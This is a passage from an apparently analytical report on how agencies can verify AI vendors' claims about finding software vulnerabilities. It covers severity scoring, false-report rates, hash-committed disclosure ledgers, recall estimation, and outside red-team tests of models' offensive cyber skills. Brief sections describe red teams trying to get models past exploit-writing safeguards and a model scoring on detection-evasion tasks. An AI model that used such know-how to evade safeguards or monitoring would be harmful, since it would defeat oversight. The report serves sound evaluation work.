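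The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Suppose a logged-in claimant can read strangers' medical records on the benefits website but can't change them. The damage value is 0.56 because the flaw causes a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage. The flaw is reachable over the internet (0.85), is easy to use (0.77), needs an ordinary login (0.62) and doesn't depend on a victim doing anything (0.85). The two parts of the score are about 3.60 and 2.84. Their unrounded values add up to about 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, or medium.

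If anybody can open an account in a minute, another rater might decide that the login is no real barrier. That changes the 0.62 to 0.85 and raises the score to 7.5. The high band starts at 7.0, so the flaw is now rated high even though the software hasn't changed.

A wrong score has practical consequences. Stenberg describes scanners that raise an alarm whenever a product contains a flaw scored above a certain level, and contracts that require companies to deal with such alarms within a fixed number of days.

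Anthropic's November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside security firms it hired, for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firms: critical | Firms: high | Firms: medium | Firms: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly in 88.0% of cases, but most of that agreement comes from flaws that both rated high. The firms agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical. An agency that used Claude's "critical" label to decide what to fix immediately would have a list nearly twice as long as the firms' ratings justify.

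The table probably also makes Claude look better than it is. The firms kept 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings at one of those two levels, compared with 69% of the real flaws in May. The ratings may have improved, but the table covers only findings on the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high flaws when reporting, so flaws that the firms marked down may be less likely to appear.

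Maintainers have been even harsher, as Garrity's September figures showed. Anthropic explains that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see. That may well be right, but outsiders can't test it. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) complained that the ledger gives ratings without the CVSS answers behind them. With those answers, a reader could see whether the two sides disagreed about how much damage a flaw could do, whether an attacker would need to log in, or something else.

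The model's results can also change from one run to the next. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt. Tenable has a reason to stress this because it sells conventional scanners that produce the same results every time, but an agency can easily check for the variation by running the model twice.

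### How often the reports are wrong

Companies usually express their error rates as a "false positive rate", by which they mean the false-report share, the share of a model's reports that are wrong. In statistics, the term means the share of all sound items that are wrongly reported, which can be much smaller. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units into which programmers divide code, and 200 of them contain a flaw. A model reports 100 functions, of which 70 are flawed and 30 are sound. The false-report share is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The statistical false positive rate is 30 out of the 9,800 sound functions, or about 0.3%.

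Anthropic's "true positive rate" can be misread in the same way. It is the share of reviewed findings that were judged real, not the share of a program's flaws that the model found. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them real, a rate of 94.2%. In the example above, the rate would be 70%, although the model found only 35% of the flaws.

The published false-report shares range widely:

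- Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, saw about 30% across its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The company was using Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the figure doesn't describe Mythos alone. It fell as the company taught the models about the software they were searching, though Axios gives no later number.
- The firms working for Anthropic found 5.8% by November, down from 9.4% in May. The May figure covered only flaws that the model rated high or critical, so the two are not directly comparable.
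- Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Anthropic reports that its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no figure.
- Curl's team rejected four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, or 80%, if the ordinary bug counts as a false report.

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of "false". Anthropic's firms count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainers won't fix it because they consider it outside the project's security boundary. Under those rules, a firm might have accepted some of the curl findings that Stenberg's team rejected. Tenable's experts were stricter, and only "a fraction" of the findings passed when they checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw and whether existing defences already dealt with it.

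The share of reports that are false also depends on the software. Suppose a model makes three false reports in any program of a certain size. If the program contains 27 real flaws that the model can find, 10% of its reports will be false. If only one such flaw is left, 75% will be. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so Mythos had few easy flaws left to find there. Five reports are also too few to measure a rate. When four out of five are false, the 95% confidence interval is 38% to 96%.

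The model did much better at finding ordinary bugs in curl. The same scan described about twenty, with hardly any false reports. Stenberg reports that 41 of 45 findings from another AI-assisted effort identified problems, but trivial ones. The models seem good at finding mistakes in code but less good at determining whether those mistakes matter to an attacker.

XBOW, a company that sells AI-powered penetration testing, reached a similar view after testing Mythos Preview. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) calls the model extremely powerful at auditing source code but "less powerful" at validating exploits, and reports that it tended to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. The model was better than many earlier models at rejecting false reports, but it also rejected some real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. A vendor that uses another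 copy of the model as a filter, as Anthropic did in April, may therefore discard real flaws along with false reports.

XBOW also tested how much a model depends on access to the running program, using web applications whose flaws were all visible in the source code. Taking away the live website still hurt results more than taking away the code. XBOW's business is testing live websites, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the finding supports the case for reproducing a reported flaw instead of asking a model to read the code again.

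In a guide to using frontier models, quoted by Axios, Cisco's engineers warn that the models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". They got better results by making the model state each claim in a form it could check, and then check it.

Many reports now reach maintainers without an outside review. In April, Carlini and colleagues described human contractors checking every report before Anthropic sent it. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them (63%) without a check by outside firms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, but the dashboard's description implies that not all had. Anthropic labels the unchecked reports as possibly containing false positives, yet it calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities" in its headline count. It had received responses to 3,635 of the reports, though a response does not by itself confirm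 a flaw, and it knew of patches for 629. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable guide than its count of confirmed flaws, though a slow one.

### What the checking costs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, 30% of them false, and each takes four hours to check. Reviewers don't know which 700 reports describe real flaws, so they have to check all 1,000. That takes 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person, or 5.7 hours for every real flaw. If only 10% of the reports were false, the reviewers would confirm 900 flaws in the same 4,000 hours.

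By November, the outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings. Reviewing these at four hours each would take 63 people a year. Sending reports directly to maintainers moves the work to projects that often rely on volunteers. By the end of May, Curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. At that pace of review, even one report a day would take 28 hours a week. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they lack capacity, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

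An agency that only wants to test a vendor's claim needs far less time, because it can check a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 reports in 400 hours. If 70 prove real, the share of real flaws among all 1,000 is probably between 60% and 78%, which would be enough to refute a claim of 94%. The sample has to be random, because a vendor that picks the reports will pick good ones.

### Committing to findings before a patch exists

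Schneier objected to taking Anthropic's word for its findings. He also wrote in June that maintainers had patched almost none of them and that there was "something fishy" about the data. A vendor can partly address this distrust by publishing a hash of each report immediately and the report itself after the flaw is patched.

Anthropic published hashes of documents about flaws it said Mythos had found, starting with fifteen in its April post. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. In mid-July, the post still showed only the hashes, but the deadlines may not have passed, because each depends on when Anthropic reported the flaw.

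The larger effort is Anthropic's ledger, which opened on 22 May and had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry is the hash of a file containing the flaw's location, the code version, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings at the time. The file also contains a separate hash of the test material that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic publishes the file once the disclosure period ends.

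Disclosure was slow at first. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. He also found the policy confusing, because details were due as soon as a patch came out according to one passage, but after a 45-day wait according to another. The ledger then received no update until late August.

If the file matches its hash, Anthropic must have had that report when the hash became public and can't have edited it since. The file includes Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly lower the rating later to agree with the maintainers.

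The ledger's "date committed", however, comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash. For example, a hash dated June might not have become public until late August. To prove the date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or severe, since a mistaken report has a hash too. It also doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without human help, or that the vendor included its failures in the ledger. Anthropic had 37,966 candidates and 7,349 ledger entries, and candidates that never enter the ledger have no hash to check.

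Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. It marks an entry as withdrawn when it abandons the entry, and also when it edits the report, because the edited file has a new hash. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the report, outsiders see only a hash and a date, so they can't tell a false report from a corrected typo. In September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4%. The count is weaker evidence against that rate than it looks, because some of the withdrawn entries may be reports that were only edited.

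An agency could learn much more from the ledger than the public can. It could pick 100 entries at random, ask Anthropic for the files in confidence, check their hashes and put each reported flaw through the confirmation steps. The hashes would stop the company from swapping weak reports for better ones. If 94 of the 100 flaws proved real, the share of real flaws in the whole ledger would probably be between 88% and 97%. No agency appears to have announced such a check.

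### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Gold Eagle, the US Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse, could do some of this checking. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle's software screens reports of flaws found with AI. Jamison reports that submissions that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for connecting finders with maintainers, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. An editor at the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before they reached analysts at its CERT Coordination Center.

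Officials have explained very little about how the software detects duplicates or what "validated" means. Duplicate reports are easy to match when they cite the same line in the same version of a program, but some describe a single mistake in different words and attribute it to different files. A reviewer may have to write a fix to find out that those reports match.

People who work on vulnerability disclosure doubt that Gold Eagle has enough staff. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international disclosure standards, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that validation is still largely human work and notes that even Anthropic depends on people for it.

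Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. The 94.2% figure gives him some support, but it counts duplicates as real, so it doesn't show that they no longer need to be removed. Chainguard also runs a coordination service that overlaps with Gold Eagle.

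Participation is voluntary, and Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to maintainers. Companies may also hesitate to tell the government about flaws that have no fix yet. A former government security chief said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that it was unclear what legal protection companies would get. A central store of unpatched flaws, which Moussouris called a "bug jackpot", would also be a tempting target.

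Other critics think the government is working on the wrong problem. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that organisations already know about more flaws than they can fix. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using has more than 1,600 entries, and Krell says federal agencies are missing its deadlines for fixing them. This is a strong objection to Gold Eagle as a way of making software safer, but a weaker one to using it to check vendors' claims, because confirming a flaw is useful evidence even if nobody has patched it.

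For that purpose, Gold Eagle would have to record which model produced each report, whether it was a duplicate, whether analysts reproduced the flaw and how the maintainers rated it. Publishing those totals for each model would show the public what share of its reports were false, as judged by a body the vendors don't pay. Vendors would still choose which reports to submit, so the figures would cover only those reports, not everything their models produced. Moussouris has urged the government to establish a baseline now, warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

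The reporting system underlying Gold Eagle has changed since the summer. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA scheduled a replacement platform, VINCE-NT, for 17 September and required all reports to CISA to use it after 17 November. By early December, officials did not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many were duplicates or how many described real flaws.

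## Measuring what a scan missed and what the model added

Suppose a model scans an agency's code and reviewers confirm 60 serious flaws. That result doesn't show whether the code contained 65 such flaws or 600, or whether a cheaper tool could have found the same 60.

To estimate how many flaws a scan missed, the agency needs to know the scan's recall, which is the fraction of the flaws in the code that it found. To learn what the model added, the agency has to run other tools on the same code, because even a model with high recall adds nothing if a tool the agency already owns finds the same flaws.

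### Planting flaws to measure recall

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant flaws, called seeded flaws, and count how many the scan finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions using the same technique to measure human security testers.

For the disability benefits website, security staff might plant 40 flaws in a copy of the code and check that each one works. If the scan finds 28 of them, its estimated recall is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 55% to 82%. If the same scan also finds 60 flaws that nobody planted, a recall of 70% implies that the code had about 60 ÷ 0.7 = 86 natural flaws and that the scan missed about 26 of them. With the recall at either end of the interval, the estimated number missed ranges from 13 to 50.

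The staff should delete the change history from the copy, or the model could look up what they edited. Private code also works better than open-source code, because a model that has memorized the public version may detect the difference.

They should also plant each flaw in a separate file. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, found that models find a much smaller share of the flaws as more of them share a file. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), an earlier paper on the same effect, found that in C code the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B caught 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. Newer models may cope better, but using separate files avoids the problem.

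### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The 70% applies to natural flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H, shows how hard it is to match the two. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched real open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers based most of the flaws on past ones but wrote them by hand so that the models could not have memorised them.

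DARPA reports that the teams identified 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's slides from the announcement, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 77% instead. Both figures seem to be based on the same 54 flaws, the number in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. That is 77% of the 70 known flaws listed in the slides, and 86% of the 63 that *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts in the scored challenges. The other seven were probably in five challenges that did not count towards the score. Both percentages combine the finds of all seven systems, so neither is the recall of any single system.

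The teams' scores don't measure recall either. Teams earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch. Late submissions earned fewer points, and inaccurate ones incurred a penalty. The winner scored 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running after those of its closest rivals had stopped.

Many of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something goes wrong, and found 34 of the 63 without AI. These were 30 of the 40 flaws in C and only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made some of the C flaws easy on purpose, to test patching. Natural flaws in well-tested software are unlikely to be so easy to find, because people have fuzzed such software for years and fixed what fuzzing readily finds. Planted flaws haven't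 been through that testing, so recall on them will often overstate recall on natural flaws.

Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Every system missed two flaws in curl that an attacker could trigger only by working through encryption or similar calculations. In PDFBox, a library for PDF files, the organisers put six flaws that caused hangs or exhausted memory behind a single entry point, a tighter cluster than is usual for natural flaws. Triggering one kept the systems from reaching others.

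Hints also affect what a system finds. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, but 15 of those were in challenges that showed the systems which code had recently changed, a hint they wouldn't get when scanning a whole repository.

An agency can avoid some of these problems by testing with natural flaws that it has already fixed. It would scan an old version of its own private code and count how many of the flaws that its staff later repaired appear in the results. Because the code is private, the model is unlikely to have seen the fixes. But the test leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which are probably the hardest to find.

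*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 95 real flaws in eight open-source projects. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws and whose own system had found all 95. They tested ten small or inexpensive models, giving each four attempts. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws, or 68%. In runs where the models first prepared a briefing on the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. An agency that measured recall on its JavaScript websites and applied the figure to its C programs would greatly overestimate the share of flaws found in C.

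### Comparing independent scans

An agency can also compare two independent scans to estimate how many vulnerabilities it missed, which doesn't require planting any. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch.

Suppose one scan finds 60 real flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second scan found 30 of the first scan's 60, so its recall is about 50%. If its 50 flaws are half of all the flaws, there are 100:

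total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the scans found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different flaws, which leaves about 20 that neither found. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) recommends a small correction, adding one to each number and subtracting one from the result, which gives 61 × 51 ÷ 31 − 1 = 99. The usual 95% interval around that estimate is about 84 to 115, so the number neither found could be anywhere from 4 to 35.

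Even that wide interval assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each scan independently finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each scan finds 40 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. The two lists share about 32 easy flaws and one hard one, so the formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 ÷ 33 = 76. Because the scans found 67 different flaws between them, the agency would conclude that about nine remained, when the actual number is 83.

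Geer relays a suggestion from earlier research to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and do the calculation for each group. Here that gives 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50 easy flaws and 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100 hard ones, and both totals are correct. But the estimate for hard flaws depends on a single shared flaw. If the scans had shared two hard flaws, the estimate would have been 50.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested the method on inspections of eight requirements documents whose flaws were already known, comparing several formulas for teams of two to six inspectors. The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was accurate enough to be useful with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a formula that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others, but with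 three inspectors that formula's median estimate was still 27% too low. Two scans are therefore too few for a reliable estimate, although code scanners may not behave like people reading requirements.

Running the same model twice is worse than using two different scanners, because the model will miss any flaw it can't recognise, however often it runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of Pillow, an image library. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 different findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run. A related formula put the total at about 302, but according to the paper this is the number of places its own scanner could report, not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow. Cloudflare makes a similar argument for using several models, because a single one will tend to examine code "through the exact same lens".

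Scanners that look for different things can cause the opposite error. Their lists overlap less, so the estimate comes out too high. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 matched all of a conventional scanner's findings on SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, but none of its findings on forged requests from other websites. The scanner's own findings served as the answer key, so this doesn't show which tool was better. The estimate also comes out too high if reviewers fail to notice that two reports describe the same flaw.

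The result may give no warning of these problems. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) notes that others have applied capture-recapture to AI security audits. Theodoro tested the method on AI agents' activity logs and found that it can fail without visible sign. An agency would do best to use at least four quite different scanners, plant some flaws as a check, and treat an estimate based on similar scanners as a minimum.

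### Measuring what the model added

An agency can measure what a new model adds by running the kind of blind comparison that CISA could add to its scans. Besides an older model and conventional scanners, the comparison should include an open-weight model and human experts. Each should have the same budget, and the models should use the same harness.

The harness can affect a scanner's results more than the model does. *RealVuln* (2026) compares scanners on deliberately vulnerable Python programs. One scanner used GPT-5.4 but found fewer than 8% of the flaws, because its harness picked only three to five types of threat to examine in each program. A reader who saw only the score might have blamed the model. A shared harness can also suit one model better than another, so the agency should run each model a second time in the harness its vendor recommends.

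Deciding what counts as the same budget is harder. In HoF-Bench, four passes with GPT-5.6 luna found 65 flaws and cost $128, while twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66. An agency that allowed each model the same number of passes, rather than the same amount of money, would miss this advantage of the cheaper models. For human experts, the budget has to cover pay. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000, enough for about 100 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour.

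The budget should also cover reviewers' time. In *RealVuln*, the scanner with the highest recall found 81% of the flaws, but only 39% of its reports were correct. The most cautious model, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, found 26% of the flaws, and 93% of its reports were correct. An agency can compare such tools by having reviewers read the same number of reports from each. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) did this, and when reviewers read at most two findings per function, the best tool found 68% of the flaws and the next best found 58%.

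Conventional scanners are a useful but low baseline. The widely used SonarQube found 6.5% of the flaws in *RealVuln*, and all three conventional scanners ranked below every general-purpose model. Comparing a restricted new model with the older model and the open-weight model is a much better way to test whether an agency needs it.

Small differences between models may be luck. Suppose the new model finds 32 of 40 planted flaws and the older one finds 28. The comparison depends on the flaws that only one model found. If the new model found seven of these and the older one found three, the difference could easily be chance, because two equally good models would split 10 such flaws at least that unevenly about 34% of the time.

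A flaw that only the new model found is better evidence, but only if the older model had several chances to find it. In HoF-Bench, in 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it did so in only some of its four identical passes. A model with a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw will miss it 60% of the time in one run, but only 13% of the time in four independent runs. A comparison based on single scans will therefore credit the new model with flaws that the older one would have found on another try.

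### Attempts to reproduce the Mythos findings

Soon after the April announcement, AISLE made the best-known attempt to reproduce Anthropic's findings with small models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, describes how AISLE cut out the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked small, inexpensive models to assess it.

All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had exploited to take full control of a system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole problem, but Qwen3 32B's answer was that the code was "robust to such scenarios", even though the model had done well on FreeBSD. Fort concluded that much of the skill in analysing flaws was already widely available, but he did not claim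 that the small models could find and exploit the flaws unaided.

*Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* reports that many sceptics, including Schneier, cited the post, and The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went well beyond Fort's conclusion.

The main objection to AISLE's test is that the models didn't have to search for the relevant code. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that they were given it, along with context and hints. Mythos Preview, by contrast, started from whole projects. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared finding a needle in a haystack with finding a "needle with two pieces of straw".

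Fort acknowledged this limitation but replied that a good harness does the narrowing itself, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. Small models are also cheap enough to run on everything, so he argued that broad coverage could make up for weaker reasoning.

The reply is partly right, but it depends on the models not reporting flaws in sound code, and a follow-up test suggested that most of them do. After a reader raised the problem, AISLE gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have done the same. They also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

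If a model wrongly reported two-thirds of a program's 9,800 sound functions as vulnerable, reviewers would face about 6,500 false reports. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a freshly repaired function still looks a lot like a faulty one. Fort answered that the rest of the system has to filter out the mistakes, which may work, but the experiment didn't test it.

HoF-Bench, which AISLE published in July, is a fairer test. The models got whole files, with a median of 911 lines per task, and no description of the flaw. Other models then filtered the findings, leaving three or four for each known flaw that the system found. But the benchmark still supplied the files to examine, and every task contained a flaw. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore measured neither the search through a whole repository nor the rate of false reports. They also ran no frontier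 model as a detector, so the results don't show how much Mythos would add. An agency with access to Mythos could run it on the same 95 flaws. If Mythos found 70, it would add little to the cheap models, but 90 would beat the 85 that all ten of them found together.

Fort's later *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* offers a comparison in which nobody pointed the models at a flaw. It counts three newly catalogued FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, after developers had patched the showcased ones. This answers the objection about searching, but it compares the two companies' whole operations and doesn't isolate the model. AISLE may have spent more money or relied more on its staff. An agency choosing a supplier may still care most about how the whole operations compare.

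Public records also suggest that useful tools have spread beyond the restricted programmes. According to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), catalogue entries named 2.6 times as many different finders between January and October 2026 as a year earlier. Most of the new finders presumably did not have Mythos. However, entries that vendors and projects issued for their own software also rose 2.8-fold, and some of those vendors had Mythos through Project Glasswing. These counts can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of models anyone can use.

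### What an empty scan shows

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a scan that finds nothing. The code may be clean, the model may have read the faulty code and missed the flaw, or the harness may have lost the flaw before or after the model ran. The report usually looks the same in all three cases, so an empty report doesn't prove that the software is safe. Planting flaws in the code helps distinguish these cases, because a harness that skips some files will also miss the flaws planted in them.

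How much an empty scan shows depends on its recall. If a scan has a 70% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, it will miss a single flaw 30% of the time and miss three flaws 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. The table gives the chance of an empty scan in several cases:

| Serious flaws in the code | 30% recall | 70% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
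| 3 | 34% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

If a scan with high recall finds nothing, that is therefore good evidence that the code doesn't have many serious flaws, but much weaker evidence that it has none, and an attacker may need only one. The table is also optimistic, because a scan that misses one flaw tends to miss others of the same kind. If a model can't correctly analyze a program's login rules, it could miss all five mistakes in them.

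Recall depends on how much the agency spends. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI review on short Python functions, some of them defective. One reading found 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight readings together found 30.0%. The eight readings also flagged 16% of the correct functions, so extra readings create more false alarms to check. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four. An agency that measures recall with a large budget and then scans its other systems with a small one will overestimate recall on those systems.

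A scan that finds almost nothing proves little about how many flaws the code contains. After Mythos scanned curl in May, curl's team accepted one low-severity vulnerability. Fort wrote in an exchange on *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* that AISLE later found six confirmed zero-days in curl. If all six were already in the code that Mythos scanned, its scan found one of the seven flaws now known. The person who ran the scan may have used a small budget, so the result is better evidence about that one scan than about the model's limits.

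Better scans may never show how many flaws remain. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) found no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice, and recommended quick patching and systems that can withstand attacks. If this is right, a scan's recall is meaningful only for particular kinds of flaw. An agency that finds nothing should therefore report what it looked for and how thoroughly, for example: "No serious access-control flaws found in 200,000 lines of PHP, using four passes at a total cost of $5,000, with 70% recall on 40 planted flaws of that type."

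## Outside red teams and auditors

An agency that lacks staff or access to a model, as CISA did in the spring, can turn to outside evaluators. They may already have skilled testers, a set of targets and an agreement with the vendor. But many of them work under a contract with the company they are evaluating, and that contract can limit what they examine and publish.

### Testing, red-teaming and auditing

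A capability test measures what a model can do. The vendor ideally removes the safeguards, and the testers run the model on targets they choose themselves, as AISI does.

Red teams that test safeguards try to get around them, for example by persuading a model to write an exploit that it is supposed to refuse. If they fail, the safeguards may be strong, or the model may be unable to write the exploit even without them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations tested the cyber skills of the company's models both with and without safeguards, which helps to separate the two explanations. Security firms also use "red team" for people who try to break into a company's network, so a contract should specify what the team will attack.

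In an audit, the evaluator examines a company's records and procedures and may never run the model. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did a similar review of part of an Anthropic report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey, a mistake that no capability test would have caught.

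Outsiders can also review a vendor's methods when repeating the work would be too expensive. OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful tasks to estimate how dangerous someone could make them, and asked outside assessors to criticise the experiments. Few organisations other than the major AI companies could have rerun those experiments. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others.

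### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* focuses on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that testers can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. The model may need to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic setup. FrontierCyber is therefore closer to a vendor's claims about real software than ExploitBench, which gives the model the flaw and the patch.

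Astra solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular groups them by how difficult it predicts they will be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty levels are less informative than they look. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium, so Irregular's predictions don't match what the models find difficult. The elite group was also probably small. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol solved at most 17.5% at any level, so its 34 successes imply at least 195 challenges below elite and at most about 30 elite ones.

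During the tests, Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One let anyone with network access to a widely used open-source database run commands on its server. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages change or delete them. A third let an attacker run code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would need another flaw to escape it. Irregular is reporting the flaws and has withheld the details, so outsiders can't yet check the findings. It also doesn't say how many of the 86 successes relied on new flaws, so that figure isn't a count of zero-days.

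Irregular also ran ten multi-stage attack scenarios, where Astra did much better than Sol, succeeding 59% of the time on average compared with 27%. On short tasks about evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If those tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, Astra is apparently no better at it than Sol. The tasks would also cover something that AISI's ranges don't, because no security team was watching the ranges.

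Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its results therefore don't support the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about zero-day exploits for hardened systems. AISI's later Zero Energy results mainly support a different part of the definition, about new attack strategies.

Irregular appears to have chosen the targets, which makes its test more independent than OpenAI's own. But its published assessment doesn't give the number of attempts, the budget or whether the safeguards were on. Nor does it say whether OpenAI paid for the work or had to approve its publication. In contract excerpts released in November 2025, OpenAI required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI also offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and listed Irregular's assessment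 of GPT-5 among the reports it had reviewed. If similar terms applied to Astra, OpenAI could have blocked results it disliked. It is hard to guess which results those would be, since a high score could raise safety concerns but also help promote the model.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

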